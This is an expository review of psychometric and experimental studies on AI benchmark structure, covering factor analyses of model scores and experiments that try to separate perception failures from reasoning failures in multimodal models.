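Even a perfect correlation between scores in two categories would not show that a single process inside a model handles both kinds of task, because a developer with more computing power and better data will probably improve separate parts of its model together.

Gabburo and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The number of parameters explained 41% of the variation in models' average scores, while model family explained 85%. Family would explain some of that variation by chance alone, because there were only about two models per family. Still, the result suggests that training data and design choices, which models in a family tend to share, matter a lot for performance across tasks.

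Two tests can also rank models almost identically even when only one of them involves pictures. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) found that several text-only benchmarks, including one on formal fallacies, correlated very strongly with DynaMath, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems. The highest correlation was above 0.9. The two kinds of test may well share a reasoning process, but only DynaMath also requires models to interpret pictures, so the tests differ in at least one way that the correlation doesn't show.

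Low and negative correlations are also poor evidence about the processes models use. Sha and Zhao compared scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of reasoning over longer texts. The correlation was −0.64 in a selected group of 188 well-known language models, which looks like a trade-off between two abilities, but about +0.50 across all 4,576 models. Adding models to the sample changed the correlation without changing how the original 188 work, so neither figure can show whether a model uses one process or two.

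Comparing a model with a modified version of itself comes closer to answering that question. Joshi and colleagues compared "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, with their standard counterparts. In relative terms, the thinking versions scored about 37% higher in mathematics but about 54% lower at reading text in images, so the same change can raise one score and lower the other. The drop doesn't clearly show that the thinking versions became worse at seeing, because a model can read a street sign correctly and then reason its way to a wrong answer. Joshi and colleagues found that these models often got stuck in unproductive reasoning on perceptual tasks, and their wrong answers averaged about 1,200 tokens.

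## Does statistical analysis recover the designers' categories?

Statistical analysis only partly recovers the designers' categories. When researchers group multimodal tasks by how models perform on them, some groups resemble designers' categories, such as reading text or spatial reasoning, while others reflect the answer format. No group matches perception or conception as a whole. In larger studies of text-only tests, a single factor accounts for most of the differences among models, so finer categories can explain much less.

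### Factors and loadings

The previous section compared categories mostly in pairs. Factor analysis, the method Guilford relied on, handles all of them at once. If every test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a model with two factors describes the score on test j as

xⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + εⱼ.

Here f₁ and f₂ are an AI model's positions on the two factors, ε is the remaining variation, and each λ is a loading, which is how strongly the test depends on a factor. When the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is also the correlation between the test and the factor. Here are some invented loadings:

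| Test | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 0.8 | 0.1 | 65% |
| Counting objects | 0.7 | 0.2 | 53% |
| Visual analogies | 0.2 | 0.8 | 68% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.1 | 0.7 | 50% |

The last column is the sum of the squared loadings. Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the results gives their predicted correlation. Reading text and counting should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58, but reading text and visual analogies at only 0.24. In practice, researchers start from the observed correlations, search for loadings that reproduce them, and then name the factors. The names are an interpretation, although most people would call these two factors perception and conception.

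In exploratory factor analysis, any test can load on any factor. Researchers often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, keeping a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

Confirmatory factor analysis tests a designer's categories more directly, because researchers decide beforehand which loadings must be zero. A designer who classifies counting as pure perception would set its loading on conception to zero. If counting also depends on conception, the factor model will predict the wrong correlations and fit the data badly.

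A bifactor model adds a general factor, g, on which every test loads. Each test also loads on one specific factor, s, for its group:

xⱼ = λⱼ(g)·g + λⱼ(s)·s + εⱼ.

A group's specific factor represents what its tests share beyond general ability. If the perception tests loaded only weakly on their specific factor, a perception score would add little information to an overall score.

Multidimensional item response theory applies the same idea to right and wrong answers on single items. With two abilities, the probability of a right answer is

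P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)),

where a₁ and a₂ play the part of loadings and b is the item's difficulty. Suppose an item has a₁ = 1.5 for perception, a₂ = 0.5 for conception and b = 1. A model one point above average in perception only has a 62% chance of getting it right, and a model one point above average in conception only has a 38% chance. Because the abilities add up, enough conception can make up for any weakness in perception. That is doubtful for the armadillo and Kevlar puzzle, since a model that can't make out the cloth can't reason its way to Kevlar.

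### Six factors in an early multimodal study

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, objected that benchmark designers sorted tasks by intuition, without empirical support. They reasoned that if two tests require the same ability, training that improves one should also improve the other. They trained four open models from 2023 (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl) separately on each of 23 tasks. They then tested the resulting versions and the original models on 29 tasks, which gave 4 × 24 × 29 = 2,784 measurements.

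This design suits the question better than a leaderboard does. Versions of the same model differ only in their extra training, so size or original training data can't explain why some do better than others.

Captioning and question-answering tasks were highly correlated and loaded mainly on a single factor, which the team thought was probably general ability. They regressed out this factor and analysed the residuals. Parallel analysis and a second statistical check indicated six more factors.

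| Factor | Interpretation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Captioning | COCO Caption, Flickr30k, TextCaps |
| 2 and 3 | Free response as opposed to multiple choice | Question-answering tasks, with those about text in images and those about general content following different patterns |
| 4 and 5 | Reading text as opposed to reasoning | OCR-VQA and ChartQA at one end; abstract puzzles, science questions and questions needing outside knowledge at the other |
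| 6 | Spatial reasoning | CLEVR, VSR |

The team had also sorted the 29 tests into nine intuitive categories, and only captioning stayed more or less intact. The visual reasoning tests split up, with the abstract puzzles joining the science questions, two datasets forming the spatial factor, and GQA behaving like general question answering. The chart reading tests also split. ChartQA, which asks for short facts, joined the reading of book covers, while OpenCQA, which asks for long explanations of charts, was at the opposite end. There was no humour factor. Tiong and colleagues think this is because the two tasks based on *New Yorker* cartoons differed too much in format, since one asks the model to pick a caption and the other to explain a joke.

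Of these results, the contrast between reading text and reasoning comes closest to the split between perception and conception. A similar contrast appeared when the team analysed seven free-response tasks separately from their multiple-choice versions. Both sets produced a factor for reading text, another for outside knowledge, and a third for general or spatial questions, so answer format can't fully explain the contrast. But reading text is only one perceptual skill, and counting, colour and object recognition did not group with it into a perception factor.

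The reasoning end of the contrast is less secure. It includes RAVEN-FAIR, a set of abstract puzzles on which the models did barely better than chance. The team considers its sensible placement there a sign of the method's power, but it could also be luck, because most of the variation in scores that close to chance is noise.

### The effect of answer length

The length of the expected answers had a surprisingly large influence. Tiong and colleagues put scores on a scale where 0 means that the extra training made no difference and 1 means that it helped as much as the best training task did. These are the averages, excluding training on the same dataset as the test:

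| Answers in the training task | Tests with 1–3 words | Tests with 6–12 words | Tests with over 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 words | −0.03 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| 6–12 words | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Over 40 words | −0.90 | −0.87 | −0.26 |

All the averages are negative, so training on one task usually made the models worse at others. The decline was smallest when the two tasks had answers of similar length. A model that has just learned to answer in one word may process images as well as before but score badly on a test that expects a paragraph. The pattern was weaker among the five most helpful training tasks in each group, where training on short answers prepared models for medium-length answers about as well as training on medium-length answers did. Answer length is a method effect of the kind Campbell and Fiske warned about, and it affected the factors as well as the averages.

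### A large general factor

Researchers have since found strong general factors in much larger collections of text-only results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance (the average of the ten squared loadings). The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

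*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 models on 163 tasks and found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance. This study covered many more tasks, so the result doesn't seem to come from an unusual choice of ten benchmarks.

Some of the remaining 25% to 30% is real information. In Krumdick and colleagues' data, up to three factors explained more variation than factors from random data would. The team also used some of a model's answers to predict its accuracy on tasks it had not yet attempted. After 16 answers, a version that assumed several abilities did about as well as one that assumed a single ability. After 128, it was more accurate on every task. The smaller factors therefore take many more answers to measure than the largest one.

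Neither study could have found a visual factor, because neither included image tests in its factor analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues separately gave ten multimodal models 140 picture puzzles based on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks. Qwen3-VL, an open model, got 49% right, while GPT-5 got 28%.

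The evidence that visual reasoning lies outside the general factor is weak. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Three of the models scored close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, and the team switched off reasoning in two models for this test because those models had been using up their output limits.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the single-factor results. The researchers tested 60 models on 44 text tasks and reported eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. These factors did not always match familiar types of task. Two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another loaded on different factors, while mathematics shared a factor with a summarization task.

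Much of the disagreement probably comes from method. Maimon and colleagues kept every factor that explained more variance than a single average test, a rule that tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis. They then used Varimax rotation, which pushes each factor toward a few high loadings and many low ones. This usually spreads a general factor across several narrower ones. Eight skills and one dominant factor can therefore both describe similar data. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

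### Comparing six structures

Exploratory studies can't measure how well a particular set of labels fits. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this with confirmatory factor analysis. It used answers to individual items from over 4,000 text-only models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with six benchmarks, to compare six ways the abilities behind those benchmarks might be related.

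In the table below, RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between items, and values below about 0.06 usually count as good. AUC measures how well the structure predicts answers the team held back, as in Desai and colleagues' study.

| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
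| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The structure with six unrelated abilities reproduced the correlations worst, although people implicitly assume it when they read each benchmark score as a separate skill. The most flexible structure reproduced the correlations best but was much worse at predicting new answers, which suggests overfitting. Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model, which did well on both measures.

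Hardy and colleagues then ran a check like the one Horn and Knapp had used against Guilford. They assigned the items to benchmarks at random, keeping the number of items per benchmark the same, and refitted the structures. The flexible structures could still fit well, and they conclude that benchmark labels explain only part of what items share beyond general ability. All six structures also underestimated how closely items from different benchmarks were related.

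Some of the specific factors still seem meaningful. After the team controlled for general ability and other differences, models with a chat template, a sign of training on instructions, scored much higher on the factor for following instructions. They scored lower on the factor for MuSR, the test of reasoning over longer texts. The first effect was very consistent across samples of items, and the second was much less so. The team suggests a trade-off between the two abilities. This is a good hypothesis to test by training models, but the comparison doesn't show that instruction training causes the trade-off, because models with and without chat templates differ in many other ways.

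### Is the general factor just size?

Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters. Among the specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, the test of academic knowledge, rose much with size. Kearns went further and argued that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. Kearns's result isn't independent of theirs, because it also used models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Kearns analyzed 4,395 models, using their scores on 19 text tasks from one of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

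In the standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then added size to the statistical model as a cause of the abilities, and rescaled the scores with a logistic transformation, which corrects for guessing and stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. After both changes, the largest factor explained only 41% of the shared variance, and the second explained 36%. Kearns concluded that including size had shown the single dominant factor to be illusory.

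Kearns's own results suggest a different explanation. A version with the transformation but without size produced nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor and adding size made little difference. Size explained 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor, but removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the correlation remained.

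Kearns interprets the three main factors in the final model as simple listing and parsing, semantic intuition, and keeping track of several steps. These abilities start to improve at successively larger model sizes, so the factors may reflect three levels of difficulty rather than three skills. If only large models can do the hardest tasks, scores on those tasks will rise together whatever skills they require. Similarly, if a multimodal benchmark's conception items are harder than its perception items, the analysis might yield two factors that match the designers' labels only because the items differ in difficulty.

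### Splitting ability by type of input

Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, used multimodal data and decided on the parts of ability in advance. They gave 24 models each question in four forms: complete, without the image, without the text, and with neither. In the simpler version of their method, a model's ability is

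θ = θ(base) + I·θ(image) + T·θ(text) + I·T·θ(cross),

where I is 1 if the model gets the image and 0 if it doesn't, and T works the same way for the text. The cross-modal part counts only when the model gets both. If a model's four parts are 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, its ability is 2.5 on complete questions but only 1.3 without the image. Each question has four matching parts for its difficulty.

The team wanted to find questions that require both image and text. They took questions from MathVista, SEED-Bench and MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, and added bad questions with swapped images or text until these made up half the test. Their method nearly reproduced the original ranking of the models from 10% of the questions. The share of bad questions in its selections was less than half that of existing methods.

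This is useful for building shorter and better tests, but it doesn't show that models have four separate abilities. Uebayashi and colleagues put the four parts into the formula, so every analysis that uses it will return four. They also don't allow any part to be negative, so adding an image can never lower a model's estimated ability, even though an irrelevant picture can make a real model do worse.

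The image and cross-modal parts also do not correspond to perception and conception. Answering "What colour is the car?" requires both the question and the picture, so it depends on the cross-modal part, even though the question is clearly perceptual. The method separates abilities by where the information comes from, while the designers' categories separate them by what a model does with it.

### Do tasks in a category respond alike to examples?

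*UniICL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a taxonomy another way, by comparing how tasks respond to in-context learning, in which a model gets a few solved examples along with a new problem. It sorts 15 multimodal tasks into perception, imitation, conception, deduction, analogy and discernment. It reports that tasks in the same category respond alike as the number of examples increases from zero to eight, while tasks in different categories don't, and takes this as empirical support for the taxonomy. The paper suggests that examples can distract a model from what it needs to see in a perception task but reveal the underlying pattern in tasks where it must infer a rule.

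Like Tiong and colleagues' training experiment, this approach compares a model with itself under different conditions. Most categories also mix tasks that require written answers with tasks that require generated images. If performance on the tasks in such a category changes in similar ways across conditions, a shared answer format is unlikely to be the reason.

The statistical support for the categories is still limited. The 15 tasks form 105 pairs, but only 12 are within a category, and conception, deduction and analogy have just one pair each. The benchmark has 1,250 test cases, or about 83 per task. Xu and colleagues also picked examples that resembled the new problem for perception, imitation and discernment, but matched examples to a rule for the other three categories. A difference between perception and analogy could therefore come from how the examples were chosen. Comparing the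 real categories with many random groupings of the same 15 tasks would show how often such a pattern arises by chance.

Even a strong result would support only a fairly narrow claim. Xu and colleagues define their categories by what the examples contribute to a solution, so the definitions already come close to implying similar responses to examples. They also use "conception" to mean learning a new word for an unfamiliar visual concept from a few examples, which is much narrower than MM-OPERA's use of the term.

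### Why the factors change with the sample

| Study | Data | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiong and colleagues | Multimodal | 4, each trained in 23 ways | 29 tasks | 1 general, then 6 |
| Maimon and colleagues | Text | 60 | 44 tasks | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Text | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | Text | 65 | 163 tasks | 1 large, up to 3 in total |
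| Kearns | Text | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 5, of which 1 or 2 are very large |
| Hardy and colleagues | Text | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | 1 general and 6 specific, set in advance |
| Uebayashi and colleagues | Multimodal | 24 | 3 benchmarks | 4, set in advance |

These numbers differ partly because the researchers used different rules and scales. The choice of models also matters, because correlations between tests usually fall when the models have similar abilities. If ten tests all correlate at 0.72, the largest component explains (1 + 9 × 0.72) / 10, or about 75% of the variance. If the same tests correlate at 0.30 among the leading models, the largest component explains 37%.

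The meaning of the factors can also change between models. Tiong and colleagues extracted factors from three of their four models at a time and checked how well these described the fourth. The error was 14 for MiniGPT-4 and 16 for mPLUG-Owl, but 63 for LLaVA and 86 for BLIP-2. When they left BLIP-2 out of the analysis, the error for LLaVA fell to 25. They consider the factors robust because the factors carried over among the three weaker models. But BLIP-2 was by far the strongest of the four before the extra training, and the others' factors described it badly. The factors may therefore not describe today's models, which are far more capable than any of these.

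The choice of tests limits which factors can appear. A factor represents what several tests share, so a single image benchmark among ten text benchmarks would mostly appear as a test with high unexplained variance. Adding five more image benchmarks might produce a visual factor, and adding five near-copies of one chart-reading test would almost certainly produce a chart-reading factor. A designer who writes hundreds of similar items for each category can create factors in the same way.

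None of these studies fitted separate perception and conception factors to multimodal items and compared them with a general factor. That comparison would require many models, as well as perception and conception items of similar difficulty in more than one answer format. For the result to support the categories, the designers' labels would have to predict held-out answers better than random labels do.

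## Can failures of perception be told apart from failures of reasoning?

Researchers can often show that a model failed a puzzle because it misread the picture, but they are much less able to estimate what share of all failures comes from misreading. Estimates range from 45% to 99%, largely because the teams used different tasks and counted failures differently. For some tasks, such as following one line through a tangle, perception and reasoning may not be separate steps.

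### Four kinds of experiment

| Experiment | Procedure | Result that would suggest separable abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Text substitution | Replace the picture with a written description and ask the same question | Some models solve the text version but not the picture version, while others describe the picture correctly and fail both |
| Probe questions | Ask simple questions about the picture, and pose the reasoning problem separately in words | Some failures come with wrong perception and right reasoning, and others with the reverse |
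| Two stages | One model describes the pictures, and then the same model or another one solves the puzzle | Changing the describer and changing the solver each affect the score, on different items |
| Changing one part | Train or alter only the image encoder or only the language model | Each change improves one kind of task and leaves the other alone |

A model may do well from text and badly from pictures only because the picture version of a task is harder, just as someone can pass an easy exam and fail a hard one in the same subject. The gap therefore doesn't quite show that the model has two separable abilities. Neuropsychologists address this problem by looking for a double dissociation, such as one patient who can no longer recognise faces but can still read, and another who can no longer read but still recognises faces. Most experiments on multimodal models have found only half of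 this pattern, with models reasoning better than they perceive.

### Probe questions

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) used probe questions in *VRIQ*, a benchmark of 1,500 puzzles like those in IQ tests. The tasks include continuing a sequence, finding the odd one out and rotating a figure. Two thirds of the puzzles use abstract shapes, and the rest use natural images.

A perception probe shows the original picture and asks about one visible fact, such as the number of red circles. A reasoning probe states the relevant facts in words, without the picture, and asks the model to apply the puzzle's rule. In the paper's worked example, three panels each contain a small shape inside a larger one, and the model has to predict the fourth panel. One perception probe asks which small shape is in the top-left panel. One reasoning probe describes all three panels and asks whether the fourth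 would have a small outline pentagon.

When a model failed a puzzle, the team checked its answers to the probes and put the failure in one of three groups:

| Perception probes | Reasoning probe | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong | Right | 56% |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | 43% |
| All right | Wrong | 1% |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is almost entirely perceptual, and that models reliably apply the right logic once they perceive the elements correctly. Their probes do show that the models perceive poorly, with failure rates of 74% on counting, 58% on position and 31% on colour, although the team designed all the probes to be trivial for people. But these results don't establish that the models reason reliably when they perceive correctly.

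The sorting rule makes it very hard for a failure to count as one of reasoning alone, because a single wrong perception probe rules that out. Models failed about 56% of perception probes, averaged over the eight kinds. The worked example has six such probes. If failures were independent, a model with that failure rate would get all six right less than 1% of the time, and even a model that got 90% of probes right would miss at least one of six on 47% of puzzles. A missed probe also may not have caused the wrong answer.

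In 44% of failures, the model got the reasoning probe wrong. Reasoning probes don't include a picture that the model could misread, yet the team suggests that most of these errors were perception errors that led to apparent reasoning mistakes. Both reasoning probes in the worked example are yes-or-no questions. If the others are similar, and each failure was judged on one reasoning probe, a model that guessed would be wrong half the time, so a 44% error rate is barely better than guessing.

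The sample was also small. The percentages are all multiples of 1/55, so the team probably classified 55 failures for each of five models. The 1% would then be three failures in total. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They averaged 26% on the abstract puzzles, where guessing gives 25% and people scored 90%. The newest model in the wider study, GPT-5.1 from 2025, scored 29%. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, and the breakdown of failures could look different for a model that solved most of the puzzles.

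Models did better on the natural images, which Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues take as further support for a perceptual explanation. The natural and abstract puzzles are of the same types, but their content differs. One natural sequence runs from frog eggs through tadpoles, and the correct next image is an adult frog. A model that knows how frogs develop can answer this without working out any visual rule.

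They also tested o3, an OpenAI model that could crop, enlarge and rotate the picture. It scored 50% on the abstract puzzles and 85% on the natural ones, compared with 30% and 54% for GPT-4o. Better access to the picture probably helped, especially with rotated figures, where o3 could turn the image to compare them. But o3 also reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-4o doesn't, and the team reports no results for o3 without the tools. In one puzzle about stacks of logs, o3 worked out the number sequence but miscounted the logs in the answer options. In another, it spent almost six minutes cropping the picture and detecting circles, but miscounted several cells and also missed the rule.

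### Describing first, reasoning afterwards

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. AI companies often cite their models' ARC scores as evidence of reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that models did badly on such puzzles mainly because they misread the pictures.

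They used three similar sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has smaller grids than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the model decides which of two groups a new line drawing belongs to. In ACRE, it sees which combinations of objects make a board light up and answers questions about new combinations. The model first described each picture separately, so that the descriptions couldn't compare pictures. It then received the pictures with their descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle.

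| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | Pictures and the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

In the most impressive result, LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model from 2023, scored 82.5% on ACRE when it solved the puzzles using descriptions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 93%, so its descriptions closed 85% of the gap between the two models. This is good evidence that LLaVA could do most of the reasoning ACRE requires. Wang and colleagues don't report the reverse combination, with LLaVA describing and GPT-4o solving, which would have shown whether a stronger reasoner also helps when the descriptions are poor.

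They also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of 200 puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. These are the totals across the three sets:

| | Pictures only | With the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 103 | 62 |
| Reasoning errors | 17 | 34 |
| All failures | 120 | 96 |

The descriptions removed 41 perception errors, but the models solved only 24 more puzzles, because reasoning errors doubled. In many puzzles, the perception problem had hidden a reasoning problem. The finding that about 80% of failures stem from perception therefore doesn't measure how many failures better perception would fix.

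Wang and colleagues argue that any gain from a model's own descriptions must come from easier perception, since the rule is as hard to find as before. But the gain could also come from the extra computation the model does by writing descriptions before it answers. The team could test this by asking the model for equally long text that doesn't describe the individual pictures.

Calling these perception failures is also odd, because GPT-4o wrote its descriptions from the same pictures it had failed on. It could extract the useful information when given one picture at a time, but apparently failed to extract or use it when given the whole puzzle. *VisRes Bench* (2025), another benchmark of visual reasoning, allows for this by listing poor integration of visual features into reasoning as a separate point of failure. *Caption This, Reason That* divides performance into perception, attention and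 memory. It found that advanced models were close to perfect at identifying an object's category but had a significant gap in tasks that required spatial understanding or selective attention. A scheme with only perception and reasoning has to classify an attention failure as one or the other, and either choice could lead a developer to work on the wrong part of the model.

*VisRes Bench* also reports that sharper images raised a reasoning score, as in the invented example in the first section. Increasing the resolution from 512 to 1,024 pixels raised scores by 11.3 percentage points on perceptual tasks and by 8.4 points on tasks that combine several rules.

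### Replacing pictures with words

Huang and colleagues used a more direct method. In 400 two-picture puzzles from MM-OPERA, they replaced either one picture or both with text. When text replaced one picture, GPT-4o's score fell on 49.8% of the puzzles, and on 16.8% it fell by at least two of the four available points. When text replaced both, the score fell on only about 8%.

The paper also reports that scores stayed the same or improved on over 87% of samples for all three models tested. This can't refer to the version with one picture and one text, where scores stayed the same or improved on only about half of the samples for GPT-4o and 77% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It fits the version with two texts, where GPT-4o's figure was about 92%.

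If so, the result is fairly strong. Depending on the model, scores improved by at least one point on 33% to 46% of the samples and fell on fewer than 13%. Random variation between runs should produce more similar numbers of rises and falls. Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with raw pictures than with reasoning from a perfect description.

The mixed version complicates this because GPT-4o often did worse when one picture was replaced. Replacing a picture removes half of the perceptual work, so a model limited only by perception should have done better. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has trouble combining text with pictures. This is plausible, and it would be another failure that is neither misperception nor bad logic. They also suggest that GPT-4o relies on visual cues that text can't capture, but if so, replacing both pictures should have hurt it more than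 replacing one.

A good score from text also doesn't prove that perception was the only problem, because whoever writes a description has to choose what to mention. Here are three accurate descriptions of the armadillo from the first section:

| Description | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|
| A small animal with hard bands across its back | What the animal is, what the bands are for, and the link to Kevlar |
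| An armadillo | That armadillos have armour, and the link to Kevlar |
| An armadillo, whose bony plates protect it | The link to Kevlar |

A model might fail with the first description and succeed with the third. The third names the animal, but it also selects protection as the relevant fact, which is a large part of solving the puzzle.

MM-OPERA's reference answers vary in the same way. For the puzzle with a hidden code, the reference describes the second picture as a QR code formed by parts of a castle, which picks out the one important detail in a fantasy landscape. For the zodiac puzzle, it mentions only a half-human, half-horse creature and the months May and June, so the model has to supply the astrology. If the texts in the experiment were like these, they gave the model some of the reasoning on some puzzles and none on others.

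Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having the model describe each picture without seeing the rest of the puzzle. But their prompts told the model to look for features that people naturally notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. In many grid puzzles, treating four coloured cells as one block is a big step towards finding the rule. They show that people find the same puzzle much harder as a list of numbers, even though the list contains all the information. They count grouping cells into objects as perception, which makes sense for human vision. Someone who counted it as reasoning could take the gains from the descriptions as evidence of weak reasoning.

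Researchers could measure how much the choice of details matters by giving the same model several descriptions of each picture. One might list every cell, another the objects, and a third the objects plus many irrelevant facts. If the score depends heavily on what the description leaves out, the description does more than replace the model's perception.

### Why the shares differ so much

Suppose a model perceives everything it needs on 25% of puzzles and reasons correctly on 80%, that the two are independent, and that a right answer requires both. It solves 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the puzzles. Three teams could describe the other 80% as follows:

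| Counting rule | Perception | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure goes into one of three groups | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| Only the earliest error counts | 94% | 6% | Not used |
| Every error counts | 94% | 25% | Not used |

All three rows are correct, but a developer choosing what to improve would learn more from calculating how much the model's score would rise if either ability were perfect. Perfect perception would raise it from 20% to 80%, while perfect reasoning would raise it only to 25%.

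The published studies differ in their counting rules and in their tasks:

| Study | Counting rule | Failures involving perception | Failures involving other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | One of three groups | 99% | 44% with a wrong reasoning probe |
| Wang and colleagues, pictures only | Earliest error | 86% | 14% reasoning |
| Huang and colleagues | Every cause that applies | 45% | 48% knowledge retrieval, 53% overgeneralisation, 23% excessive caution or limited insight |

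The figures from Huang and colleagues come from 300 answers that scored 2 or less, 50 for each of three models on each of MM-OPERA's two tasks. The percentages add up to well over 100% because many answers had more than one cause. GPT-4o's answer to the hidden-code puzzle counts under both perception and overgeneralisation, because the model missed the code and then fell back on "creativity" as the link. VRIQ would have put this answer in either the perception group or the combined group, depending on how GPT-4o did on a reasoning probe.

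The difference between 45% and 99% is too large to come only from the counting rule. MM-OPERA's questions often show familiar things and require cultural or historical knowledge, while VRIQ's abstract puzzles require carefully counting and comparing shapes. Perception should therefore cause a smaller share of failures in MM-OPERA.

Even 45% may be too high, because Huang and colleagues count some answers as perceptual failures when the model saw the picture correctly. In the musical pun about "C" and "see", GPT-4o accurately described a person holding a magnifying glass to one eye, but they classify the failure as perceptual because the model didn't extract the concept of seeing. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised the peach basket and the basketball hoop but didn't connect them through the history of basketball. Huang and colleagues cite this answer as an example of missing knowledge in one place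 and label it a perceptual failure in another.

The pattern of a model's mistakes can sometimes identify the cause more convincingly. *Seeing Without Understanding* used controlled tests on board games such as chess to check separately whether models could see the board, understand the rules and think ahead. When models misread a board, they tended to misplace neighbouring pieces in the same direction, as if part of the image had slid sideways. Poor strategy wouldn't cause that, so researchers can recognise this kind of misreading from the model's answers.

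### Tasks that are hard to put into words

All of these methods assume that a model could finish perceiving before it starts reasoning. In the position paper *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue against designing multimodal models this way.

The argument that failures of perception and reasoning can't be told apart is strongest for tasks such as deciding whether two lines cross, rotating an object mentally or following a path. Someone following a path looks at one stretch, works out where it leads and then looks there, so each look depends on what they concluded from the last. A description of the picture written beforehand would have to include every detail they might need. In most multimodal models, the encoder processes the picture once, before the language model begins to reason, and later conclusions can't change the encoding.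 If a model loses track of the path, it may be impossible to say whether its perception or its reasoning failed.

They add a mathematical argument, which is easy to state with the encoder E and connector P from the first section. Suppose two pictures x₁ and x₂ have different right answers, but

P(E(x₁)) = P(E(x₂)).

If two pictures are converted into identical inputs, no amount of reasoning can let the language model answer reliably about both. But Gao and colleagues assume only that the converted versions are close together, and a network can learn to use small differences.

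The Turing Eye Test, built to check this view, contains text hidden in scenes, distorted 3D characters, patterns like those in colour-blindness tests, and fused Chinese characters. Fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored at or near zero. Even with 32 attempts per picture, no model averaged above 0.4%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt helped very little.

The team then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the tasks:

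| Part trained | Hidden text | 3D characters | Colour patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Connector only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Image encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| All parts | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

Few experiments locate a weakness this clearly. For these tasks, the problem was in the encoder, and training the language model could not make up for it.

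The results support the broader argument much less well. The retrained encoder sent its output through the same connector to the same language model, which then got about 90% of the answers right. So converting the picture into the language model's format had not destroyed the necessary information, and perceiving before reasoning did not prevent the model from answering correctly. The tasks also mostly require reading what is in the picture, not rotating objects or following paths. On the hidden-text task, accuracy rose when the team shrank the pictures, so a model that could resize images might have solved more of them without a new architecture.

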